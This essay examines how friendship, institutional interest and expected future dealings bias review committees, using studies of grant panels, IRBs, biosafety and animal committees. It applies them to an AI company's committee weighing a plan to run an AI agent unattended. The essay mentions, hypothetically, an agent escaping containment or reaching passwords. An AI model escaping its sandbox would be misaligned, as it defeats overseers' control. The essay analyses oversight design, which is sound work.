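Judging whether a plan will keep an AI agent contained is partly technical, and one might expect personal ties to affect technical judgments less than decisions about promotions. The journal *PLOS ONE* provides a test of this because it tells reviewers to judge only whether a manuscript is scientifically valid, not how important or novel it is.

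In *The sociology of scientific validity*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to one journal. They measured how close each reviewer was to the authors in the co-authorship network, where a co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were to the authors.

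A bonus of that size would rarely change a verdict by itself, since it is about a ninth of the gap between neighbouring grades. Reviewers two steps from the authors in the network were kinder than those three or more steps away, although neither group had much to gain from doing the authors a favour. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore attribute most of the effect to schools of thought. Reviewers near the authors in the network tend to share their views on disputed questions and find the same methods convincing.

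The researchers had no separate measure of each manuscript's quality, so they could not tell whether near reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Some reviewers two steps away may also have known the authors personally, since people meet their collaborators' collaborators at conferences and dinners. If so, ordinary liking would explain part of what looks like a shared school of thought.

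The result makes it doubtful that a purely technical checklist would remove the influence of personal ties on a safety review committee. Reviewers at *PLOS ONE* had a narrow technical question to answer and still disagreed widely, with an agreement score of 0.19, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even without any friendship, shared assumptions could also lead a committee to approve work it should halt. If all the members learned containment from the same few people, they could all accept Paul's plan for the same bad reason.

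### Telling bias from knowledge

When a reviewer favours work close to her own, the committee can't easily tell whether she is biased or has seen something that others missed. Danielle Li, an economist, found a way to separate the two at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grant panels consist of working scientists. The method in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier version of an article published in 2017, relies on bias and knowledge having different effects. Bias should help every applicant connected to the reviewer, while knowledge should help only the good ones and hurt the bad ones, because a reviewer who understands the work is harder to fool.

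In Li's model, a committee should fund a project if its expected quality is higher than U, the expected quality of whatever else the money could buy. A neutral reviewer follows this rule. A connected reviewer also gets a private benefit, B, from seeing the project funded, so she recommends it whenever she expects its quality to exceed U − B. As a result, the committee funds some projects with expected quality between U − B and U, which it should have rejected.

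Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 100, U is 60 and B is 5. The connected reviewer recommends anything that looks better than 55, which is a mistake for projects between 55 and 60. But suppose she can judge quality to within 5 points, and the neutral reviewer only to within 20. The neutral reviewer might rate a project of quality 45 at 62 and recommend it. The connected reviewer would rate it at 50 at most and turn it down. Whether the committee is better off with her depends on how large her bias is compared with her advantage in accuracy. Li shows that if B is too large, the committee does best to ignore her, and so loses her knowledge too.

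To estimate the two effects, Li used an equation that can be simplified to this:

funded = a + b × quality + c × connection + d × (quality × connection)

The number c measures bias as how much a connection raises or lowers an applicant's chances regardless of the application's quality, and d measures knowledge as how much more closely the decision follows quality when the panel includes someone connected to the applicant.

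For the equation, Li needed a measure of quality that covered applications that never received money. The main NIH grant requires so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research even if the panel rejects them. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted their later citations. Funded and unfunded applications with the same score had similar citation counts, so winning the money did not seem to inflate the measure.

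Li counted a reviewer as connected to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more and so have more connections, which meant Li could not simply compare connected applicants with unconnected ones. NIH panels have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who come when needed. The permanent members read more applications closely and have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. The two kinds of reviewer had similar scientific records, so whether an applicant's connections were permanent or temporary probably depended on luck rather than on the applicant's quality.

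The data covered 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. One extra connection to a permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. That is a relative increase of 3.1%. Teplitskiy and colleagues give the figure in Li's published article as 2.2%. In the 2013 version, Li attributed 0.5 of the 0.7 points to bias. Gaining as much on merit would have required an application about a quarter of a standard deviation better.

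The connected reviewers were also better at judging applications. Each additional 100 citations that the work later received raised the chance of funding by 0.67 percentage points for an applicant with no permanent connection, and by 1.09 points for an applicant with one. A weak application could therefore do worse with a reviewer who knew the applicant's work than with one who didn't.

This bias occurred even though panel members voted anonymously, as one would expect if they sincerely preferred work like their own. Li also found larger effects on whether an application won funding than on its score, and suggested that reviewers indulge their bias more when it might decide the outcome.

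### The price of removing every connected reviewer

Using the same estimates, Li calculated which applications the panels would have funded if they had treated applicants with permanent connections like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed. Connected applicants would have won fewer grants, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations overall. The panels would have lost slightly more by giving up the reviewers' knowledge than they gained by removing their bias.

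*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) states in the abstract of its final version that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports a loss of around 3% from excluding closely linked reviewers, and quotes Li's warning that a clubby field may discourage newcomers from joining. Citations would not capture the work of someone who never applied. The calculation also removed the connections only hypothetically, and a real panel of strangers might have read the applications more carefully or argued about them differently.

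This does not mean that Ruth should review Paul's plan. NIH rules already barred applicants' co-authors, advisers and colleagues from the discussion and the vote. The connected reviewers in Li's data had read the applicant's papers and found them useful, a much weaker tie than six years of working together. The Spanish committees did include close associates, and their bias outweighed the benefit of their knowledge. Together, the two studies support keeping reviewers who know the work but being much more careful about those who are close to its author. The Swedish scores suggest that even this may not be enough, because a tie to one member can influence the others after that member has withdrawn.

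The two kinds of error also differ more in severity in safety decisions than in grant review. Li measured both refusing a good grant and funding a poor one in citations, whereas a missed halt might injure thousands of people and a false halt might delay a team by three months. The worst missed halts may come from plans with a flaw that only a specialist would notice, like the passwords in Paul's plan, and a committee that removed its specialists to avoid bias could approve such a plan unanimously. The severity of a missed halt therefore doesn't by itself justify removing anyone with the slightest bias.

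It matters whether a tie only tips borderline cases or can also get a really bad project approved. The Spanish data are mildly reassuring, since connections helped strong candidates more than weak ones. Evaluators seem to have been more willing to push for a friend they could defend. Li's finding that bias had more effect near the funding line is consistent with this. In Spain, however, everyone could see a weak candidate's publication list. Ruth may be the only member who can see the problem with the passwords, in which case she could let it go without embarrassment.

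### Hiding the author's name

If reviewers don't know who wrote a proposal, they can't favour it because they like the author, draw on what they know about the author, or worry about hurting a friend. They can still prefer work that fits their own assumptions. Experiments that hide names should therefore help show which of these influences matters most, though the best-known ones have tested the effect of an author's fame rather than friendship with the reviewer.

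*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference. Four reviewers read each paper, and only two of them could see who had written it. The odds of recommending a paper by famous authors were 1.63 times as high for reviewers who saw the names as for those who didn't. For papers from leading companies, the odds were 2.10 times as high.

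Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers the same finance paper but varied the author information. When reviewers saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the name of its little-known co-author. Few of those reviewers can have been the laureate's friends, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of friendship. But it makes it hard to believe that expert reviewers judge only a paper's content. A star engineer's containment plan might likewise get a more lenient review, even from people who have never spoken to him.

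Another experiment, by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, bears more directly on shared assumptions. It studied how scores for research proposals depend on how close the proposal is to the evaluator's own expertise. With the applicants' identities hidden, evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field, presumably because specialists see more of the faults. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) also describes this result.

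This fits poorly with the view that reviewers mainly favour their own school of thought, because a blinded reviewer should still recognise and prefer her own school's methods. Specialists may be naturally severe and become lenient only when they know whose work they are reading. But two people can work on the same topic and belong to rival schools, so closeness of subject is not the same as closeness in a co-author network. An experiment that showed the same proposal to an author's friends and to strangers, with and without the author's name, would provide stronger evidence.

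Hiding Paul's name would achieve little inside an AI company, because Ruth and everyone else on the committee know who wants an agent to run unattended for a month. It might work better with a reader from outside the company, but that reader then couldn't consider whether Paul keeps his promises, which is useful to know.

### From scarce money to dangerous projects

Reviewers in nearly all of these studies were allocating something scarce. The NIH rejected more than 80% of applicants, and in Spain about ten candidates competed for every position. Rejection was normal, and a reviewer who helped a friend took the money or the job from another scientist. A safety committee that approves Paul's project takes nothing from a rival. The people whom an accident might hurt are not at the meeting and may never learn that it took place.

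On a committee that approves most of what it reviews, a refusal would also single Paul out in a way that an unsuccessful grant application does not. Both differences suggest that reluctance to hurt a colleague could matter more in safety review than in peer review. On the other hand, a reviewer who would happily give a friend an extra fifth of a point for competence might be horrified at the thought of letting that friend do something that might kill people, especially if she works in the same building. Studies of grants and promotions can't show which consideration is stronger, so it would be wrong to use the Swedish bonus or the Spanish 78% as an estimate for an AI company.

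The closest evidence on stopping dangerous work comes from biology. In 2014, scientists signed rival petitions about experiments that make viruses more transmissible. One group wanted a longer moratorium, and the other argued that existing safety rules were good enough. In *Disparate foundations of scientists’ policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017) matched 378 signatories to 19,257 publications to find out who had collaborated before the dispute. Scientists tended to sign the same petition as their past collaborators.

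Supporters of the moratorium came from many fields, and their collaborators' positions predicted their own even after Edelmann and colleagues controlled for research topic. Among defenders of the experiments, research specialty was the better predictor. Virologists and immunologists were especially likely to sign, although most signatories on either side did no such experiments and had no direct financial interest in them. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that these specialists knew the laboratory precautions well and had reason to trust them. They might also have shared their field's habit of underrating its own risks, and the signatures don't show which explanation is right.

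People choose collaborators who think as they do, so the study doesn't prove that anyone persuaded anyone. A public petition is also very different from a vote on one colleague's experiment. Still, ties in the study were most closely associated with calls to stop, which suggests that they don't always work in favour of letting a project continue. If Ruth's closest friend on the committee shared her worry about the passwords, their friendship might give Ruth the courage to mention it.

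AI companies also have fewer people to choose from. Li's panels drew on 18,916 reviewers, so the NIH could exclude an applicant's collaborators and still find someone who understood the work. In Spain, candidates in smaller disciplines could expect 56% more close ties on their committees than candidates in large disciplines, and about twice as many weak ones. Each close tie also helped them more.

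The specialists who can judge whether an AI agent will stay inside its sandbox are also a small community. Many have worked together, and they move between rival companies, as Scandinaro did when he left Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team. If a company excluded everyone who had worked with Paul, cited him or had the same teachers, it might have nobody left who could find the passwords.

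## Reviewing work from one's own institution

Even if Ruth has no personal tie to the person whose plan she reviews, she may have a reason to approve it, because her employer gains if the project goes ahead. A hospital that approves a drug trial receives money from the sponsor. A university collects a payment for overheads on top of most federal grants. At an AI company, a new model brings in revenue, and a reviewer who owns shares benefits a little herself. Replacing Ruth with a colleague who has never met Paul would remove the friendship but not this incentive.

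An accident would hurt the employer too, so approval isn't always in its interest, but it rarely pays for all the damage. Suppose a project would earn an institution $10 million and has a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, twice the gain, so the project should stop. If lawsuits and fines would make the institution pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $2 million, and it can expect to come out $8 million ahead by continuing. A committee member who wants what is best for her employer would then approve a project that she would refuse if she considered everyone affected.

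The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which can't work here because every insider would have to step aside. IRBs instead look for stakes that only some members have, such as consulting fees from the company whose drug is on trial. Klitzman uses the term "indirect financial" conflicts for gains or losses that fall on a member's colleagues or institution, and found that boards handled these much less confidently. An AI company both employs its internal reviewers and owns the projects they review, so they all have a tie that would disqualify an IRB member.

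### Pressure to approve

Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, led two surveys that asked IRB members about pressure from their employers. In 2005 his team sent questionnaires to 893 members at 100 institutions and got 574 back, or 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials*. In 2014 the team put the same questions to a random sample of 1,016 members at 115 medical schools and teaching hospitals. The response rate was 68.5%, according to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine.

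The comparison between 2005 and 2014 uses fewer people. *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015), a press release about the results, gives 439 members for 2005 and 493 for 2014. Since 493 is just under half of 1,016, the published response rate probably excludes people who turned out to be ineligible.

*Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2005, 18.6% of members had felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a protocol, the written plan of a study. By 2014 the figure had fallen to 10.0%. The confidence intervals (15.0% to 22.9%, and 7.6% to 13.0%) don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. According to the press release, the members felt these protocols were "not ready". Their employer wanted them to set aside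 their own doubts, which can lead members to withhold objections.

If the tenth of members who had felt pressure were spread randomly across boards, a board of seven would have a slightly better than even chance of including at least one of them. They probably aren't spread randomly, and a few hospitals with insistent deans could account for much of the total.

The percentages count members who felt pressure, some of whom may have voted against the protocol anyway. They leave out members who have adopted the employer's view so completely that they no longer notice pressure. The fall between the two surveys could therefore mean that institutions interfered less, or that they interfered less openly. The surveys don't show how many unsafe studies went ahead because of pressure.

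### Members who voted despite a conflict

The surveys also covered members' own ties to industry. In 2005, 37.2% had at least one, compared with 32.1% in 2014, which is not a significant change, though the share paid to give companies' promotional talks fell from 13.8% to 4.2%. Campbell's team counted a member as having a conflict when a protocol involved a company the member had a relationship with, or one of that company's competitors. Federal rules forbid members to vote on such a protocol, but 35.2% had done so in 2005 and 24.9% in 2014.

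Press accounts differ on which group these percentages describe. A trade newsletter, *IRBs have improved polices regarding COIs, but some problems remain* (2015), reported that about one in four of all members surveyed had voted improperly. But the abstract by Vogeli and colleagues refers to members with a conflict of interest, and the hospital's announcement, published by Medical Xpress as *Study of IRB members' industry relationships finds improvement, but some issues persist* (2015), refers to a quarter of "respondents with conflicts".

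The 35.2% figure makes much more sense as a share of the smaller group. Only 37.2% of members had any industry tie in 2005, so if 35.2% of all members had voted on a protocol in which they had a conflict, nearly everyone with a tie would have done so. The Los Angeles Times reported that fewer than 7% of the 2005 respondents had discussed or voted on such a study.

It is possible to estimate roughly how many people had conflicts. When n people answer a question and a share p of them say yes, the margin of error is about

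1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In 2005, 54.9% of members with conflicts said they always disclosed their relationships. In 2014, 80.0% did. Both figures have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which implies groups of about 60 people in 2005 and 40 in 2014, ignoring any adjustments for how the team drew its sample. The 24.9% who voted in 2014 would then be about ten people. With groups this small, a fall of ten percentage points could easily be chance, but there could also have been a real improvement that the survey was too small to detect.

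Members can vote improperly without being biased. Campbell told the newsletter that some might not know the rules, and that others might vote because the board needed a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. In 2014, 32% of members still didn't know whether their board had a policy on conflicts of interest.

In the 2005 survey, 85.5% of members believed that industry relationships did not inappropriately affect members' decisions, Imaging Technology News reported. Neither survey examined cases that went wrong to see whether a relationship had played a part, which Campbell told the magazine researchers would need to do to establish the effect on studies.

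The 2014 survey suggests that bias can run against a sponsor as well as for it. Among members, 8% reported a bias in favour of industry in how colleagues presented protocols to the board, and 14% reported a bias against it. Some presenters may have had ties to a rival company, and others may have been trying too hard to look independent. Members with industry ties may also have mistaken fair criticism for hostility.

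### Who decides that a member should leave

In a separate survey, Campbell's team asked the chairs of IRBs at 107 medical schools and research hospitals how they managed conflicts. Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members' industry contacts often lacking* (2009) reports that every chair who had dealt with a member's conflict in the past year said no such member had voted. Yet about a third of the members with conflicts in the 2005 survey said they had voted. The two surveys covered different periods and partly different institutions, so both answers could be accurate. Campbell concluded more harshly that many chairs "have no clue" about members with industry relationships.

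Chairs are unlikely to know about a conflict that members don't have to report. About a quarter of the boards had no set process for disclosing industry relationships, and only one of those required its voting members to disclose anything. 68% of chairs said their board had a written definition of a conflict. On the other boards, the chair, the whole board, the member with the conflict, or someone else decided what counted as one.

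Klitzman's interviews also showed that boards relied on members' own judgement, though they differed in what they expected of a member who admitted to a conflict. At one board, the chair reminded everyone at each meeting to disclose conflicts and recuse themselves if necessary. Members who recused themselves left before the vote but might stay for some of the discussion to answer questions. Klitzman points out that a member who stays can sway the decision simply by hearing what colleagues say about the project.

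Some members stepped out when a competitor's study came up. On boards made up of senior researchers, members often had to leave because they were involved in so many studies. Only seven of Klitzman's 46 interviewees were ordinary members. The rest ran or administered the boards, so they may have had the same blind spot as the chairs in Campbell's survey.

Several interviewees described the institution's interest in the result. One director said that drug companies send more trials to a board with a good record, so "from a *business perspective*, faster turn-around pays off". He added that this held only if the quality of review didn't suffer. But members who know that speed brings in trials have a reason not to ask for more time.

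In another case, researchers at a university planned to use employees' health records to find out whether low-paid staff had the same access to care as highly paid staff. The university's president and administration refused to allow the study, citing the confidentiality of the records. Klitzman's interviewee thought the university had a conflict of interest, since the study might have embarrassed it. Privacy was a reasonable concern, and the story comes from one side, but it shows how an employer's interest could produce a false halt. An AI company could have a similar motive to block a safety test whose result might delay a launch.

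### What happens in the meetings

Interviews and surveys depend on what members remember and are willing to admit. Laura Stark, a sociologist and historian, attended the meetings of three IRBs for her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that boards relied heavily on what she calls local precedents. Members recalled how their board had handled similar studies and treated the new one the same way.

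Precedents save time and keep a board's decisions consistent. They also lead conscientious boards to diverge, so that one routinely accepts a design that another routinely sends back. A favour can also set a precedent that nobody intended. If a board once approved a risky design because a respected colleague proposed it, the next researcher can ask for the same treatment, and members who refuse will seem unfair.

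Stark also noticed that members read proposals for signs of the researcher's character. Spelling mistakes and carelessly completed forms made them wonder whether the researcher would be careless with people. This inference is sensible when the board has little other evidence, but it means the board judges the person as well as the plan. A local researcher whom members already consider careful therefore starts with an advantage over a newcomer.

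Stark observed board meetings but could not rerun them with a stranger's name on the proposal, so her book is better evidence of how boards reason than of how often a shared employer changes a vote. An AI company's committee will build its own precedents with each model it reviews. If the committee accepted weak monitoring for the last release, a member who objects to the same monitoring this time has to explain why she said nothing before.

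### Biosafety committees and their minutes

The NIH sets the rules for IBCs in its guidelines on engineered genetic material, which apply to institutions that receive its support for such research. Like an IRB, an IBC must have at least five members, but at least two of them must have no other affiliation with the institution, whereas an IRB needs only one such member. Those two must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

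The conflict rule is narrow. It bars a member from taking part in the review of a project in which she is engaged, expects to be engaged or has a direct financial interest, except to provide information that the committee requests. It doesn't cover friendships, membership of the same department or the institution's own gain. A virologist with no current or expected role in an experiment, and no direct financial interest in it, may vote on it even if the professor in the next laboratory is running it.

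The guidelines also require institutions to give the public the minutes of IBC meetings on request. In 2004 Edward Hammond tested this. He ran the Sunshine Project, a small organisation that campaigned against biological weapons, and asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' recent minutes. Some refused, and others sent minutes with so much blacked out or left out that a reader could not follow the review. Hammond reported in *Mandate for Failure* (2004) that some committees rarely met and others had apparently never met.

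Hammond was a campaigner, and an institution that ignored his letter may still have had a committee that did its job. But it is hard to find an innocent explanation for a committee that has no minutes because it has never met. Its members' independence hardly matters if they never get the chance to object.

Hammond's requests later uncovered a more serious failure at Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university broke the law by not reporting the infection to the federal authorities. After Hammond obtained records of the case in 2007, the government suspended the university's research on dangerous biological agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The case shows that an institution can have a strong interest in keeping safety records private, and a member who wants her objection in the minutes would have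 to overcome that interest. It is not evidence about how any IBC member voted.

Since June 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required institutions to post the approved minutes of new institutional biosafety committee meetings on a public website. NIH also publishes the committees' membership lists. People no longer have to request the minutes, so an inactive committee should be easier to spot. Institutions may still remove private and proprietary information.

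Publishing minutes may make a member less willing to approve a weak plan, because neighbours and journalists can read them, but also less willing to criticise a colleague in a document that anyone can find. NIH's guidance reduces the second worry a little, because minutes don't have to attribute each remark to a named person, and some institutions also have written bans on retaliation against IBC members. No one appears to have compared how often committees refused or changed projects before and after the rule.

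A presidential order of May 2025 increased what an institution can lose from dangerous research. It paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make viruses or bacteria more harmful or easier to spread, and required agencies to write stricter rules. Under the order, the government can treat a researcher's violation as the employer's and cut the institution off from federal life-science grants for up to five years. In the example at the start of this section, that penalty would raise the institution's share of the damage well above a tenth, so a committee member who stops a dangerous project would be protecting her employer as well as the public.

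### The same experiment before two committees

The closest thing to an experiment on whether committees favour work from their own institution comes from animal research. In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) collected three recently reviewed animal behaviour protocols from each of 50 randomly sampled US committees. Another committee in the study then reviewed each protocol, so all 150 projects received two decisions.

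The two decisions differed in 118 cases, so the committees agreed only about 21% of the time. The second committee's decision was statistically unrelated to the first. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the home committees had approved 98% of their own protocols and had rated them much more favourably than the outsiders did. In the second review, reviewers judged 61% of the protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

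The lack of a statistical link is weaker evidence than it sounds. If home committees approved 98% of 150 protocols, they failed to approve only about three, too few to show whether outsiders would have picked out the same ones. The difference in leniency between insiders and outsiders is more informative.

Loyalty to the institution is one of several possible explanations for that difference. The home committee may have known from experience that a laboratory treated its animals well. It could call the researcher about an unclear paragraph, and may have settled problems informally before the vote. The outside committee's decision had no consequences, so its members could be strict without delaying anyone's work. Local precedents of the kind Stark described would also make committees disagree, even without favouritism.

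Plous and Herzog did look at one of these explanations, that differences in procedure might have accounted for the conflicting decisions. To test it, they also compared how individual reviewers rated particular features of each protocol, according to Varga's (2013) *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*. The reviewers disagreed about every feature except the pain that the animals were likely to feel, which was also the only feature for which they had detailed criteria. This suggests that precise criteria can help reviewers agree, although agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

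An earlier study found a similar pattern. Varga reports that Dresser sent four invented protocols to 32 US committees in the 1980s. The committees generally agreed that the experiments should cause less pain, but they agreed less about whether using animals was justified. An AI company's committee faces both kinds of question. Its members may agree on whether an agent can reach a password and still disagree about whether running it unattended for a month is worth the risk.

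### Who sits on the animal committees

Hansen and colleagues studied who sits on these committees at 21 leading research institutions. On average, 67% of the members were animal researchers and another 15% were veterinarians. Only 10% had no affiliation with the institution, and animal researchers held 93% of the chairs. Hansen and colleagues argue that such members hesitate to criticise friends, especially since most discussion takes place face to face and members don't vote anonymously. The members also need one another's goodwill when their own protocols come up for review.

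The argument is plausible, but the study counted committee members and didn't examine how they voted. Hansen and colleagues left the question of whether membership affects decisions to later research. At least one of the study's authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which opposes animal experiments. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to consider them separately from the conclusions.

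A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a committee favors its own institution. Swedish rules reserve half the seats on animal research committees for unaffiliated lay people and animal welfare experts, yet Varga reports that these committees also approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000. They demanded changes to 18.1% first. Applicants who expect a serious review may prepare better proposals and drop their worst ones. Varga notes that no accepted standard exists for how many proposals a committee should reject.

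A more recent review, *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 studies, some of which used meeting transcripts or the committees' own documents. In one survey, some members said they had joined to make sure that the committee didn't obstruct their research. Members in another study reported that they examined research less closely because they trusted the applicant's expertise. Existing funding could also make a project seem more worthwhile.

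In a different survey, however, members said that an applicant's credentials had no effect on the quality of review. That answer may be unreliable. Milford and colleagues found that members said they searched thoroughly for alternatives to using animals, but transcripts and application forms contained only occasional discussion of such alternatives. People who overestimate their own thoroughness may also overestimate their independence. The same caution applies to the IRB members who thought that their colleagues' industry ties did no harm.

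Almost none of this research examines whether the committee made the right decision. Varga found 19 studies of animal committees up to 2012, and very few measured results. Those few counted approvals or checked whether researchers complied with decisions, so they could not show whether the committees had reduced animals' suffering.

### The complaint that boards are too strict

Many researchers complain that IRBs are too demanding. Rice (2011), in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, argues that these boards are so slow and demanding that scientists turn to animal experiments even when studying people would teach them more. Rice, an anaesthesiologist, had done both kinds of research. His department had hired someone just to handle IRB applications but had no such post for animal protocols.

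Rice cites several studies of the money and time that local review takes. In a Parkinson's disease trial at many hospitals, 76% of the changes that local boards made to the consent form only inserted the institution's standard wording. The boards made no substantive changes to the study plan, and the process cost more than $100,000. In a study of cancer care at 65 institutions, three review boards had already approved the plan, but 20 of the local boards required changes to it, and the delays exceeded a year.

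These burdens are real, since delaying a useful treatment can injure patients just as an unsafe trial can. But most of Rice's examples concern delay and paperwork, and very few concern refusals. A board can spend months on the wording of a consent form and still go easy on a colleague's dangerous procedure. Correcting a form doesn't offend anyone much, and it lets members feel thorough. Evidence that IRBs are burdensome therefore doesn't show that they are independent.

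Rice's contrast between IRBs and animal committees is harder to dismiss. The two often belong to the same university, and insiders dominate both. If a shared employer were enough to make reviewers lenient, researchers should find both committees easy, but Rice found the animal committee easy and the IRB an obstacle. He is one researcher arguing a position, and the studies he cites don't compare the two committees on matched projects. Still, his experience suggests that something besides a shared employer affects how lenient reviewers are.

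One possible explanation is how much of the damage falls on the institution. A patient injured by a trial can sue, unlike an animal, and the government can suspend a hospital's research on people, as it did at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 after a healthy volunteer died. An IRB member who demands another safeguard may therefore be doing what her employer wants, while a member of an animal committee who does the same may only be costing it money. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. If it is right, the strictness of an AI company's committee will depend partly on how much the company would have to pay when its models harm outsiders. If the company expected to pay for little of the damage, its reviewers' incentives would be closer to those of an animal committee than to those of an IRB.

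## Expected future dealings

Even if Ruth were not friends with Paul and had no interest in her employer's profits, she might still need his team's computers or his vote on her next project. This need can influence her without any threat from him.

People who expect to keep meeting tend to do each other favours, since each can often help the other a lot with little effort. Paul moves Ruth's job up the queue on a Friday, and she answers his questions on a Sunday. They may never mention a bargain or even think of one, but each would notice if the other stopped. An approval can become another favour, since signing off on Paul's plan takes Ruth very little effort and saves his team months.

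Avoiding quarrels takes even less coordination. Paul's help was always voluntary, so Ruth could hardly complain to anyone if he became slower to give it.

### What a halt vote costs

Suppose a member sees a danger and weighs it against the trouble her vote will cause. She votes to halt when

b × π > c

Here b is the value she places on preventing the harm, π is the chance that her vote is pivotal, and c is the damage to her future relations with colleagues, where dealings further in the future count for less.

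Say that Ruth expects twenty more dealings with Paul and loses 0.5 at each if she votes against him. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and the units don't matter as long as b and c share them.) With a discount factor of 0.9, each dealing counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so

c = 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 3.95

On a committee of seven under majority rule, Ruth's vote is pivotal if exactly three of the other six vote to halt. There are 20 ways to pick three people from six, so if each of them votes to halt independently with chance q,

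π = 20 × q³ × (1 − q)³

| Chance that each other member votes to halt | Chance that Ruth's vote is pivotal (π) | Value of preventing the harm (b) above which she votes to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 271 |
| 0.2 | 0.082 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 0.185 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.3125 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.082 | 48 |

When the others are as likely as not to vote to halt, Ruth votes to halt if b is above about 12.6. When their chance falls to 0.2, b has to exceed about 48, although the plan is just as dangerous. She therefore has less reason to speak up when she expects the others to stay silent. Her vote is as unlikely to matter when the chance is 0.8 as when it is 0.2, but at 0.8 the committee will probably stop the project without her.

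A whole committee can approve a project that every member thinks is dangerous because each expects most of the others to approve it. Suppose that all seven members see the danger, that each would lose as much as Ruth by voting to halt, and that the values they place on preventing the harm are spread evenly between 0 and 25. If everyone expects about half the others to vote to halt, the members with values above 12.6 will do so. That is about half of them, which gives the committee close to an even chance of stopping the project. If everyone expects only one in five of the others to vote to halt, a member would need a value above 48 to do so. Nobody has a value that high, so the committee approves the project unanimously.

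Cutting the number of expected dealings from twenty to ten lowers c only from 3.95 to 2.93, because the nearest dealings contribute most of it. But if Ruth were leaving after two more dealings, c would be less than 0.9, and with even odds on the others she would vote to halt whenever b was above about 2.7.

A member who values honesty for its own sake doesn't fit the model. She votes to halt even when she is sure to lose, as the resident who criticised his own department's studies might have done. The model also leaves out the effect of an argument on the other members. If Ruth explains the problem with the passwords and two colleagues change their minds, she has influenced three of the seven votes. The model also omits what happens to her if the agent escapes and the minutes show that she approved the plan. On a body that holds no vote, such as OpenAI's SAG, π would be the chance that her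 objection changes the chair's recommendation or the chief executive's decision, which may be harder for her to guess.

### Vote trading in figure skating

Figure skating judges meet one another season after season, and each judge's marks affect the results of skaters from the other judges' countries. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said, and later denied, that the head of her federation had pressed her to favour a Russian pair in return for Russian support for French ice dancers.

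The economist Eric Zitzewitz looked for such exchanges by comparing scores in figure skating and ski jumping in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006). In both sports, judges gave higher scores to athletes from their own countries than other judges did. Skaters at the 2002 Olympics finished about two places higher if a judge from their country sat on the panel, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*.

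Ski jumping judges compensated for a colleague's national bias, while figure skating judges appeared to trade votes and score in blocs. Judges in both sports would meet their colleagues again, so repeated dealings don't always lead to an exchange of favours.

Appointments may explain part of the difference. National federations chose the skating judges, and biased judges were more likely to get to the Olympics, whereas ski jumping judges were chosen centrally and biased ones were less likely to go. A skating judge who helped another country's athlete may therefore have been thinking about her own federation at least as much as about the judge beside her. Zitzewitz also inferred the trading from scores without observing any deals, so judges from allied countries could instead have shared a taste in skating.

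Both sports discarded extreme scores, which should limit the damage one biased judge can do. Zitzewitz concluded that they discarded too much, especially in skating, where the practice wasted information and may have made vote trading easier. A safety committee that only counts votes for and against discards even more information, since a terrified member counts the same as one with a slight doubt. Skating officials later hid which judge gave which mark, but this did not reduce the favouritism.

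### Judges who don't dissent

Unlike skating judges, who could lose their places on the panel, US federal judges have their jobs for life, so they would not hold back a disagreement for fear of dismissal. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) studied "dissent aversion", a judge's reluctance to dissent even when she disagrees with the majority.

Three judges drawn at random usually decide a case in the federal courts of appeals. A dissent makes work for the other two, because the judge writing the majority opinion has to answer it. In a sample of 1,025 published decisions, Epstein and colleagues found that majority opinions were nearly 1,400 words longer when there was a dissent, after controlling for other differences between the cases. Colleagues who resent the extra work may be less willing to join the dissenter's own opinions later.

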